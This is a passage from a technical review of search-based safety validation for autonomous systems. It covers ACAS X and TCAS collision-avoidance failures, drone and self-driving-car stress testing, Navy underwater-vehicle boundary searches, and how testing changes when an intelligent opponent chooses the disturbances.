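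### Failures with two aircraft

Several NMACs happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. In one, ACAS X advised the first aircraft to climb. By the time its pilot responded, it was below the other aircraft, so the climb took it back towards danger. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but the pilot needed another three seconds to respond, and the NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft had also been turning towards each other, which left less time to recover. Like this one, most of the NMACs had several causes.

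In another group, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes until one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just before they passed. ACAS X could not separate them, given the five-second reaction time and the limits on how hard an aircraft can manoeuvre.

Other pilots first moved in the wrong direction, such as descending for five seconds before complying with an advisory to climb. ACAS X seemed to resolve most of these cases, and those that ended in an NMAC usually involved a very aggressive manoeuvre. Fast turns could also cause problems because ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's path from its distance, direction and altitude. In one NMAC, an aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended steeply.

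### Three aircraft with contradictory instructions

ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. In each pair, the unit with the lower transponder address chooses first and tells the other not to climb or not to descend, so that one goes up and the other down. With three aircraft there are three pairs and eight possible combinations of instructions. In six of them, one aircraft should go above both others, one should go below both, and the third, which receives conflicting messages, stays level between them.

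The other two combinations are circular because A should pass above B, B above C, and C above A. All three aircraft then receive conflicting messages. In the NMACs the search found, ACAS X gave all three the same vertical rate, so they gained no vertical separation as they closed horizontally. One encounter reached an NMAC after 38 seconds, even though every pilot obeyed.

The ACAS X developers already knew about this fault, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The search found it without being set up to look for it, which is good evidence that the method can expose a design flaw.

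In another three-aircraft failure, one aircraft had a second below it and a third descending from above, and it came too close to one while trying to avoid the other. Lee and colleagues were unsure whether any advisory could have resolved the encounter.

### ACAS X against TCAS

The differential searches returned ten paths per encounter, or 27,000 in each direction. With ACAS X as the system under test, 28 paths had an NMAC that did not occur with TCAS. With the roles reversed, 39 paths had an NMAC with TCAS that did not occur with ACAS X.

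Many of the ACAS X failures involved high vertical speeds. In one, two aircraft approached each other vertically at more than 70 feet per second each, so they could close 700 feet of altitude during a five-second delay. ACAS X issued both a level-off advisory, but they crossed in altitude before they could level off. It then strengthened the advisories in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter with TCAS, the system issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely.

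In two other examples, TCAS avoided the NMAC by alerting earlier. ACAS X waits longer to avoid needless alerts, and this tradeoff contributed to the late alerts in these failures. On one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, ACAS X alerted 121,267 times, compared with 252,656 for TCAS.

The clearest TCAS failure was an encounter in which the aircraft crossed in altitude three times:

1. The aircraft approached almost head-on at nearly the same altitude, and one changed its vertical speed after 17 seconds.
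2. They crossed in altitude just as TCAS issued its first advisories. Obeying those advisories brought them closer together vertically.
3. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the pilots followed the old ones during their three-second delay and crossed a second time.
4. The pilots then obeyed the reversed advisories, which sent them back across each other's altitude. The third crossing was an NMAC, 40 seconds into the encounter.

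Measurement lag probably contributed. Neither system can measure the other aircraft's vertical speed directly, so both estimate it from altitude reports rounded to 25 feet. ACAS X uses a better estimation method, and in the same encounter it told the aircraft to cross slightly earlier and did not change that instruction.

The search found 39% more NMACs with TCAS than with ACAS X, and Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that this agrees with random sampling. The comparison is weaker than the percentage suggests, because several of the ten paths from one encounter can be small variations on the same failure. Counting encounters instead gives 22 for TCAS and 10 for ACAS X. If the encounters are independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The much larger random studies are better evidence that ACAS X is safer overall. The differential search is more useful for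 showing engineers where ACAS X is worse.

### How the team judged the failures

The team sorted the NMACs by hand and dismissed most of them as operationally very rare. It put all 28 differential failures of ACAS X in the same category, partly because pilots seldom make a violent vertical manoeuvre close to another aircraft, and a traffic alert would normally have warned them that it was there. The simulator did not model the effect of these alerts, so the team considered the failures even rarer than the traffic model implied.

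ACAS X could guard against a sudden dive by alerting whenever two aircraft were about to pass each other, but pilots would then receive many more needless alerts and might come to distrust the system. For civil traffic, it is reasonable to accept a very rare failure in order to avoid this, assuming the other aircraft's pilot isn't trying to cause a collision.

The published probability figures are little help in checking the team's judgement of how rare a failure is. One ACAS X failure, in which an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, had a probability density of $2.7\times10^{-4}$, the highest of any two-aircraft example in the paper. Yet the team described such manoeuvres as very rare. Both can be true, because the density ignores how unusual the starting conditions are. In another example, the team could not say how the aircraft would have reached their starting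 positions.

The results became part of the safety case that led RTCA to accept ACAS X. Flight testing still found problems that the search was unlikely to find, because the search had used noise-free sensors and pilots who did not react to traffic alerts. Katz and colleagues report that nine months of flights across the United States led to changes in the traffic-alert logic and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

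### ACAS sXu for small drones

ACAS sXu is a version of ACAS X for small drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, presented in 2022. A failure occurred when two drones came within 50 feet of each other horizontally and 15 feet vertically, a zone with less than 1/600 of the volume of the one used for airliners. Deep reinforcement learning performed significantly better than the tree search used in the earlier ACAS X tests.

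In a related NASA test, the search controlled the drones' turns, vertical speeds and forward acceleration, and the aircraft began to comply with an advisory after one second. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, report that the trained policy produced a failure 97% of the time. This figure measures how effectively the policy caused failures, not how often drones would come that close in ordinary traffic. It is not comparable with the 18 encounters out of 100 for ACAS Xa, which came from a different search on different aircraft.

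### Estimating how probable a failure is

An engineer who can cause failures 97% of the time still needs to know how often they would happen on their own. The probability density of a single path doesn't give that frequency, and Lipkis and Agogino warn that people can easily misread its tiny values as proof of exceptionally low risk.

The method is a form of importance sampling that reuses the trained policy. At each step the program draws an ordinary disturbance. In 95% of steps it then adds the disturbance the policy selects, which pushes the run towards failure, and in the other 5% it leaves the draw unchanged. The usual importance-sampling weights then correct for the added disturbances. A single policy can cover several kinds of failure if different starting conditions lead to them.

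The published trial used a much simpler problem than ACAS. An aircraft approaching a runway drifts in gusty wind and makes no corrections, and the run counts as a failure if it lands too far left or right. The exact probability of failure is $4.02\times10^{-13}$, so random sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce one failure. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million further runs, the new method's estimate was $3.25\times10^{-13}$, which is 19% too low.

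That is impressive for so rare an event, but the standard deviation of the estimate was $1.38\times10^{-13}$. Two standard deviations either side of the estimate gives a range of about $0.5\times10^{-13}$ to $6\times10^{-13}$, a factor of 12. The method also tends to make the system look safer than it is, because the estimate is consistently too low if the policy has not fully learned how to cause failures. Accuracy usually gets worse as runs get longer. For ACAS sXu, the researchers reported the 97% figure but no failure probability.

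### Denser traffic and later drone tests

Later work moved from single encounters to streams of traffic. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei tested a neural network that keeps aircraft apart by adjusting their speeds. Thirty aircraft flew along two crossing routes, and a learned policy controlled one, two or five uncooperative aircraft among them. With one, an average of 2.02 aircraft per run came into conflict with another, compared with 1.20 when the uncooperative aircraft flew at random speeds. With two, the averages were 3.89 and 2.12. With five, they were nearly equal, at 5.30 and 5.20.

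Guo and colleagues call this adaptive stress testing, but their reward depends only on how close the aircraft get, not on how probable their actions are, so the method is closer to falsification. The aircraft could only slow down, hold their speed or speed up, which kept their behaviour from becoming too strange.

The network could also fail when every aircraft followed its advice. A search over the minimum and maximum permitted speeds found a setting that put 5.40 aircraft per run into conflict, compared with 2.60 for the worst setting found by random search. Chance may have inflated both numbers, since each comes from the worst setting its search found. Even so, poorly chosen speed limits could apparently do about as much harm as five aircraft trying to cause conflicts.

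Researchers have since applied other kinds of search to small drones. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) uses fuzzing, which feeds a system many varied or unexpected inputs. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses a fast approximate model to help choose the tests. An annual competition for search-based testing tools now has a drone category. Most of this work is civilian. *White paper* (2026), which discusses transferring such research to defence, notes that researchers have validated these tools on ordinary faults and unusual flying conditions but not on jamming or the loss of sensors. It suggests keeping the search methods but changing the score so that they look for the failures jamming would cause.

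## Searching for avoidable, varied and borderline failures in cars and naval vehicles

The most probable failure is not always the most useful to an engineer, because it may be a crash that no driver could have prevented or a slight variation on one the search has already found. Researchers met both problems soon after they applied adaptive stress testing to automated cars, and they changed the search's reward to deal with them. A group working for Navy test ranges instead looked for conditions in which a mission narrowly succeeds or fails.

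### Who is to blame at the pedestrian crossing

In the crossing tests that compared tree search with deep learning, Koren and colleagues sent a simulated car along an otherwise empty two-lane road at a target speed of 25 miles per hour. The car used a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for following traffic. It treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stop behind and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. At each step, the search set six numbers per pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of position and speed. In the disturbance model, pedestrians usually keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction, whatever the car does.

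The pedestrians' paths help explain why deep learning's collisions were less unusual. With one pedestrian starting 2 metres away, tree search made the person almost stop and then turn sharply into the car, while deep learning found a smoother path that needed less acceleration. With two pedestrians, tree search made one accelerate hard across the road even though the car hit the other.

The most useful of the three collisions was the one that Koren and colleagues blame on the car. The pedestrian started 4 metres away and walked straight ahead. The car had very little time to brake because it did not look for people approaching the crossing, and the remedy is to make it look beyond the kerb. In the other two set-ups, the pedestrian walked into the car, which was not at fault. The search returned those crashes because the tester had defined the failure event as any collision.

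Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, narrowed that definition to collisions in which the car had driven badly. They judged its driving by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules under which no collisions would happen if everyone obeyed them. The rules set a minimum safe distance. For a car approaching a person who is crossing the road, the distance along the road is

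$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\rho$ its response time, $a$ the most it may accelerate before it responds, and $b$ the braking it must then apply. A situation is dangerous when the two are too close both along the road and across it. From then on, the rules require a proper response, such as braking at rate $b$. If a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, the car has responded properly as long as it does not move sideways towards the person.

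The assumed response time affects whether a collision counts as the car's fault. At 25 miles per hour, with the braking rate that Corso and colleagues used, the safe distance is 9 metres for a car that responds instantly and 22 metres for one that takes a second. If a person steps out 15 metres ahead, a collision would be the first car's fault because it could have stopped, but the second car would be excused under the rules because it could not. Corso and colleagues assumed an instant response because their simulated car had no delay, and they advise industrial users to choose these values carefully.

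In the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a set fraction of the time steps. The same fraction replaces the miss distance as guidance in runs that do not fail, on the assumption that worse driving is closer to a crash. (The published formula subtracts a multiple of this fraction, which would steer the search away from bad driving. The stated purpose requires the opposite sign.)

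The team trained a search policy with each reward and drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car drove improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

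### Finding more than one kind of crash

Corso and colleagues also changed the reward to stop the search from returning the same crash repeatedly. They tested this on a harder version of the crossing, with a pedestrian on each side and two cars, one 17 metres behind the other. A run failed if the first car came too close to a pedestrian or the second car came too close to the first. Tree search had to return 25 failures.

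The new term gives each failure a bonus proportional to its average difference from the best failures found so far. To measure the difference between two runs, the program divides each path into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment and averages the distances between matching centres. If three pairs of centres are 1, 2 and 3 metres apart, the difference between the runs is 2 metres.

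| Type of failure | Original reward | With variety bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to a pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Too close to a pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Second car too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, the lead car stopped well before the crossing in all 25 failures, and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car. With the variety bonus, the same number of search iterations revealed two serious faults, late braking by the lead car and close following by the second. An engineer who saw only the original results might have concluded that the cars had no serious faults.

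Failures with different paths don't always have different causes. Two pedestrians can walk into a stopped car from opposite directions, and the paths will differ greatly even though the finding is the same and equally useless. This may be why 15 of the 25 failures were still the pedestrian's fault. Combining the two terms should help, since the blame rule would remove those 15 and the bonus would spread the search over the rest. Corso and colleagues tested each term separately and left the combination for later work.

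Both terms also stop the search from returning the most likely failure overall. Instead, it returns the most likely failure that meets the blame rule, or a compromise between likelihood and novelty. Ignoring unavoidable crashes is reasonable for a car designer, who can do nothing about them. The designer of a military vehicle has less reason to ignore unavoidable failures, because an enemy can exploit them too.

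### Looking for the edge between success and failure

Navy test ranges need to choose a few informative tests because each trial in the water is slow and expensive. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help them choose. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the tool's aim as finding *performance boundaries*, places where a small change in the test causes a large change in how the vehicle performs. Testers learn little from running a mission in the water if the vehicle will complete it easily or has no chance of completing it. Near a boundary, the outcome depends on a decision by the vehicle's software.

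Their example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that has to cross a 2-kilometre area to a goal and return to a recovery point before its battery runs out. The area contains three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide. The search can move each one east-west and north-south, so six numbers define a test. The vehicle detects obstacles using sonar with a range of 1,000 metres. It keeps estimating the distance left to travel, and if that exceeds what the battery allows, it heads straight for the recovery point.

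RAPT records whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it got back, which gives four outcomes. In one layout, the vehicle might reach the goal and return with a little charge left. If an obstacle moves slightly, the detour might become long enough that the vehicle turns back early. Those two layouts are on opposite sides of a boundary between outcomes. The team gave the vehicle simple software so that there would be boundaries to find.

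The search begins with a small batch of tests and fits a *Gaussian process* to the results. This statistical model predicts the score of an untried test and gives the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the tests already run. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, gives the value of trying test $x$ next as

$$M(x) = |\nabla\mu(x)|^{g}\,\sigma(x)^{v},$$

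where $\nabla\mu$ is the slope of the predicted score, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, and $g$ and $v$ set the weight of each. Suppose one candidate has a slope of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has a slope of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With $g=v=1$ their values are 0.4 and 0.5, so the program explores the less familiar place. With $g=2$ the values are 1.6 and 0.5, and it examines the steep place more closely. It runs the best candidates, refits the model and repeats.

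The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so Mullins developed a faster version that uses the nearest completed tests. A candidate gets a high value if those neighbours had different outcomes and are far away. When the search ends, the program gives the engineer each test paired with the closest one that had a different outcome. Comparing the two tests can show which change made the difference.

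Mullins compared the methods on artificial mathematical functions whose boundaries he knew. The table gives results for a function with three inputs. A Sobol sequence, the standard method here, spreads tests evenly over the whole space. LOLA-Voronoi is an established adaptive method designed to make a model accurate everywhere.

| Method | Share of 3,000 tests that fell near a boundary | Tests needed to cover 90% of the boundaries |
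|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 3.5% | 26,200 |
| LOLA-Voronoi | 4.2% | Not reached |
| Gaussian process | 7.4% | 21,300 |
| Nearest neighbours | 12.2% | 12,100 |

The nearest-neighbour search covered the boundaries with fewer than half as many tests as even sampling, but it lost this advantage when Mullins added inputs that had no effect on the outcome. Another version gives more weight to the inputs it estimates to be important. In the same test, its precision fell by only about 15%, compared with about 90% for the unweighted search.

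Mullins then applied the weighted search to a larger underwater mission with 18 variables, including the start time, the tide and a window for surfacing to transmit data. Each method had a million runs. The weighted search put 20% fewer samples on the most common boundary and at least 50% more on each of the others, so it found more examples of rare changes in behaviour. The two tests in a pair were only about 10% closer together on average. Nobody knew where the true boundaries were, so this trial could not show how many either method had missed.

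One pair of tests from this mission shows how hard such results are to predict. The tests differed in many respects, but Mullins traced the change in outcome to the transmission window. In the first test, the vehicle stayed safe but used so much energy trying to pass a barrier that it could not finish its tasks. In the second, a shorter window made it give up on the barrier sooner, so it had enough energy left to finish them. On the way home, however, it became trapped between the barriers and a forbidden zone, and as its energy ran down, its safety rules directed it through the zone.

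### Taking the boundaries into the water

In November 2017 the APL team tested some of RAPT's predictions at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington. The team used an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 1.5 metres long, running APL's autonomy software. The Iver2 had no sonar for detecting obstacles, so software simulated both the no-go areas and the sonar readings.

The team had 24 runs in the water. It selected five pairs of tests from about 120,000 completed simulations, with the two tests in each pair on opposite sides of a different boundary. Before the trials, it simulated 2,000 small variations of each test and found that some pairs were very close to other boundaries that the main search had missed. For two of the pairs, it prepared spare versions with the tests further apart, in case the vehicle behaved slightly differently in the water than in simulation.

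The trials needed those spares. Actual currents had almost no relation to the tidal data in the simulator, and the vehicle's speed did not match the simulation either. The results were as follows:

| What the pair tested | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Entering a no-go area near a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Abandoning a waypoint | The predicted change occurred, but the rest of the route differed |
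| Cutting the mission short to transmit | Showed the change after the team altered the transmission windows |
| Resuming the mission after transmitting | Showed the change after the team reduced the starting battery charge, though the vehicle turned back earlier than predicted |
| Transmitting before the other tasks | Matched the simulation, but bad weather allowed only one run of each test |

These results are better evidence for the kinds of boundary that RAPT found than for their exact positions. The vehicle changed its behaviour in each of the five ways, but an engineer could not have relied on the simulator to predict the battery charge at which the change would happen. Mullins describes the work as the first to turn search-based tests into field tests, and the laboratory installed the software at Keyport to design more such tests.

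Boundary search is also harder when the same test can end in different ways. In one simulated mission, small navigation errors gave the vehicle an even chance of getting home or hitting an obstacle. If randomness is greatest near a boundary, the search still works, but the boundary becomes a wide band. If random failures occur everywhere, each one looks like a boundary, and the search's advantage falls sharply as their rate rises from zero to 10%.

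A boundary pair also does not show how often its conditions occur. A range officer choosing between two boundaries would still need a disturbance model, or a judgement about what conditions an enemy could create. But the pair shows how much margin the vehicle has. Counting a safe mission as a plain success would be misleading if a slightly stronger current would have made it fail.

### Learned traffic and faster testing

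Some engineers want to know how often a car will crash in ordinary traffic, which they can't learn just by finding avoidable or borderline failures. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments, then corrected the estimated crash rate for how much more often those manoeuvres occurred than in ordinary traffic. This is importance sampling, with a neural network choosing how to distort the traffic model.

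Training such a network is difficult because it learns nothing from harmless moments, which make up nearly all ordinary driving. The team removed these moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested the method with a real automated car on test tracks, where the car responded to simulated vehicles as though they were on the road. Evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. As with any such rate, the result holds only for the traffic model used to produce it, not for roads where other drivers are trying to cause a crash.

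A generative model can cover more of the possible failures than a search that returns one path. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to turn random noise into whole runs of a robotic system, just as many image generators use one to turn noise into pictures. They trained the model in rounds to produce runs closer and closer to failure, and it found more distinct kinds of failure than earlier black-box methods.

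### Valid failures and root causes

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) built the test for avoidable crashes into the search. It trained one car to cause collisions with another on a simulated two-lane highway. At each step the attacking car could change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. A collision earned the full bonus only if it was valid, meaning that the attacker had left enough room when it began its manoeuvre. Formulas in signal temporal logic rejected collisions in which the attacker cut in too closely, braked too close in front of the other car or accelerated into it from behind.

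The second stage used a genetic algorithm to vary the starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds in the successful attacks. The attacker repeated its recorded moves while the car under test responded freely. With the same total of 4,000 runs, the two stages together found 60 to 70% more valid failures than the trained attacker alone. Running the stages one after the other worked better than running them at the same time.

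The choice of reward mattered more than whether the attacker could react. An earlier learned attacker, which could react during a test but received the same reward for every collision, found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed all its moves in advance. The learned attacker outperformed the genetic algorithm only after Humeniuk and colleagues changed its reward to favour valid collisions.

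Their definition of "enough room" is demanding for the car under test. It assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and adds a minimum gap of 5 metres. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, about 56 miles per hour, the attacker may cut in 10 metres ahead and brake, and a resulting crash still counts as a failure of the car under test. A human driver would need much more room. The standard is defensible for a computer, but a tester who assumed a slower reaction would reject some of these crashes.

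The program also grouped the failures by their sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking. About 200 distinct failures found for each of the two driving programs fell into about 12 patterns. In many of them, the car under test changed lanes without enough space or failed to brake when the car ahead slowed. An engineer can review 12 patterns far more easily than 200 crashes, but these results come from a two-dimensional simulator with only two cars.

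*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the code of the system under test to generate varied tests. It tested the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system that sorts traffic situations into 14 types, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. It extracted 80 possible transitions between types from the code, then combined transitions with other vehicles' manoeuvres to make tests. Guided fuzzing changed those manoeuvres to bring the car closer to a collision, to getting stuck or to missing its destination.

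The search ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours. The team reduced these to 156 distinct cases and traced them to 15 root causes. It patched four of the causes, and those problems disappeared with no apparent side effects. The tests covered 63% of the decision outcomes in the planning code. This method needs access to the source code, which the ACAS X team did not have.

### Language models that write tests

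Searches need simulator programs that describe each test, and these take time to write. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model to write them. An engineer supplies an ordinary driving scenario and a fault, such as a camera that drops 10% of its frames. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, then writes a program that adds the fault without changing the road or the intended manoeuvre. The driving software runs on the kind of small computer a car would carry, while a simulator supplies the camera images.

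During development, the researchers ran the model's attempts, compared them with tests that engineers had written by hand, and fed back the errors. They then trained the model on 600 corrected examples and tested it on 200 unseen combinations of scenario and fault. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control modules, the share of programs that compiled rose from 68% to 96%, and the share of compiled programs that ran successfully rose from 81% to 93%, so 89% of all programs worked, compared with 55% before training.

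The dangers also ranked in broadly the same order in the generated tests as in the handwritten ones. When the camera dropped 10% of its frames, the car completed 62% of overtaking missions in the generated tests and 55% in the handwritten ones, but more than 90% of vehicle-following missions in both.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the model makes preparation 72 times faster, assuming each fault type takes 12 hours by hand and 10 minutes with the model. Running 1,000 tests would still take 200 hours, so a whole campaign with 20 fault types would be only about twice as fast. FaultGene writes the tests that an engineer requests. It does not search for failures, so it will not produce a test for a fault the engineer hasn't thought of.

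In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose using a language model to read the record of a failed drone flight, suggest an explanation and write the next test, perhaps with stronger gusts or an earlier loss of satellite navigation. They have no experimental results yet, and they warn that the model could invent convincing but false explanations. They want every explanation to cite specific events in the flight record so that an engineer can check it.

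### A search over attacks

Hickey and Vlahopoulos, in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, combined several of these aims in a military setting. They used a genetic algorithm, as the Navy researchers had in the 1990s, to test a ground vehicle that follows another in a simulated convoy. The score rewarded severe faults, varied tests and an even spread of outcomes. It also compared each run with one that had no interference, so a mission the vehicle barely completed scored differently from a clean one.

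The disturbances were attacks on the follower's GPS that blocked the signal, shifted the reported position by a fixed amount, or made it drift gradually. The algorithm chose each attack's start time, duration and strength. It found many more conditions that caused failure than random interference did. The failures included falling too far behind, leaving the path and running out of time.

Some of the attacks were small. An offset of 1.1 metres was enough when combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second, which adds 6 metres of error every minute. An engineer could easily mistake errors of that size for ordinary GPS inaccuracy, at least at first. The algorithm could adjust the three kinds of attack in ways its designers had not tried, but it could not add new kinds.

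## How an intelligent opponent differs from a random disturbance

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for failures as an opponent would, but ranks them by how likely they are under ordinary conditions. Although this works well for accidents, a real opponent's actions don't follow those probabilities, so the tester needs a different model of how disturbances arise.

### Three kinds of environment

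As before, let $x$ be the sequence of disturbances in a run, $p(x)$ its probability, $F$ the set of sequences that end in failure, and $\rho(x)$ the robustness of the run. Let $\pi$ be the policy of the system under test.

In a *random* environment, chance produces the disturbances and the tester knows their probabilities. The problem is to compute the chance of failure or find the most probable failure:

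$$P_{\text{fail}}=\int_F p(x)\,dx \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{x\in F}\,p(x).$$

In a *bounded worst-case* environment, anything within a set of limits $B$ can happen, and the tester assigns no probabilities. The problem is to find out whether anything within the limits breaks the requirement:

$$\min_{x\in B}\,\rho(x)<0\,?$$

In a *strategic* environment, an opponent with aims, costs and beliefs chooses the disturbances. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of policies it could carry out, $v$ the value it places on the outcome, $c$ the cost of a policy and $b$ its beliefs about the system. It chooses

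$$\sigma^{*}\in\arg\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\ \mathbb{E}_b\big[v(\sigma,\pi)\big]-c(\sigma).$$

The tester has to work out $\sigma^{*}$, run it against the real system and measure the harm. Testers rarely know $v$, $c$ and $b$, so they have to repeat this for a range of plausible opponents. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists motives for car hacking that range from insurance fraud to clearing the road ahead of the attacker's own car, and each would lead to a different attack.

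An intelligent opponent can choose a disturbance that breaks the assumptions behind a safety analysis. For example, the drone that fails when three gusts add up to at least 4.5 fails in about one run in 213 in random weather. If no gust can exceed 1.4, the total cannot exceed 4.2 and the drone is safe. But if an enemy can fly a much larger aircraft overhead and hit the drone with a single gust of 4.5, the one-in-213 figure no longer applies because the gust isn't random, and the drone is no longer guaranteed to be safe because the gust is far above 1.4.

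If a tester set the limits wide enough to include every possible opponent, almost any system would fail somewhere within them. The strategic model narrows the search to attacks that an opponent would gain from making.

### What probability means when someone chooses

A natural gust of 4.5 or more occurs in about one step in 300,000. Once an enemy can produce such gusts at will, the natural rate no longer indicates how often the drone will meet one.

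In the ACAS X tests, Lee and colleagues set aside a sudden dive as extremely unlikely. Pilots seldom fly that way by accident, but an enemy who wants a collision might do it on purpose. If a military drone used similar avoidance logic, an enemy could repeat the dive at every encounter. Earlier alerts would help against the dive, but they would also let the enemy push the drone off course just by flying near it.

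An enemy could also ignore its own advisories altogether, which the simulated pilots in those tests never did.

Risk analysts have had a similar dispute about terrorism, which Rios and Rios Insua summarise. One side holds that analysts can assign probabilities to attacks just as they do to natural disasters, because every probability depends on what the analyst knows. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that an attacker acts on what the attacker knows, which may include the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The middle attack would then become the most likely, making the ranking wrong.

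Secrecy does not remove the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and a success kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can cut the deaths from one kind of attack to 100,000, or from both kinds to 200,000. The attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work. Their figures give these expected deaths:

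| What the attacker can find out | Defend against B only | Defend partly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who assumes that the attacker knows no more than the experts would defend only against B. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out does better to defend against both, which limits the loss to 144,000. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reach a similar conclusion in *Nature plays with dice*. They find that defenders should concentrate resources where they have the most effect when the threat is chance, but spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an opponent. Engineers with limited time for repairs face the same choice.

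Records of past attacks can also mislead. Brown and Cox imagine records in which attack A succeeded 46% of the time and attack B only 11%. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% of their A attacks and 10% of their B attacks. Both groups did better with B, but the elite had mostly used A. A defender who strengthened protection against A could push both groups towards B, which works better for them.

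A tester can still assign probabilities to an enemy's choices. But those probabilities have to come from a model of what the enemy wants and knows, and they may change as soon as the tester repairs the system.

### Replacing probability with the enemy's cost

A natural way to adapt AST to an intelligent opponent is to keep the search and change the reward. AST rewards each step with $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$, so it looks for the most probable failure. If the tester replaces that reward with $-c(x_t,s_t)$, where $c$ is the effort the opponent needs to produce the disturbance, the search looks for the failure that takes the least effort to cause.

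For normally distributed gusts, AST in effect applies a penalty of $x^2/2$ to a gust of size $x$. Three gusts of 1.5 have a total penalty of 3.4, and one gust of 4.5 has a penalty of 10.1. An enemy who needs one flight for each gust, whatever its size, would need three flights for the first attack and only one for the second, so the attack that AST penalizes more is the easier one for the enemy.

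In a tree search that works with random-number seeds, the tester has to change the disturbance distribution as well as the reward. If only the reward changes, the simulator still draws each disturbance from the old model, so a gust of 4.5 would almost never come up, however small its penalty.

Security evaluators already score attacks by difficulty. *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual for Common Criteria, an international scheme that certifies the security of computer products, adds up points for five factors. The table applies these factors by analogy to the two attacks on the drone, with made-up but plausible ratings.

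| Factor | One gust of 4.5 | Three timed gusts of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | One week: 1 | Two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Access needed | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 5 | 21 |

In Abouelnaga and Jakobs's bands, an attack with a total score of up to 9 needs only an attacker rated "basic", and one with a score of 20 to 24 needs an attacker rated "high". The weather is about 850 times more likely to produce the three gusts than the single gust, but an attacker can produce the single gust much more easily.

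These scores are rough. Common Criteria describes its point values as "not mathematically proven", and a similar scale for cars gives 10 points for six months of preparation where Common Criteria gives 17. That difference alone can move an attack into a higher band. Scores can also fall quickly, for example when someone publishes a tool that lets beginners do what used to take an expert.

To use cost properly, the tester would need to know the enemy's budget, how costs combine, and how hard the attack is to discover. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) sets a budget for automated driving by limiting how many times the attacker may interfere in a run. AST sums over the steps, but an enemy who has bought a jammer can use it a hundred times for little more than the price of using it once. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (2022) estimates how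 hard an attack is to discover from how much of the space of disturbances a search has covered, though an enemy with inside information could find the attack sooner.

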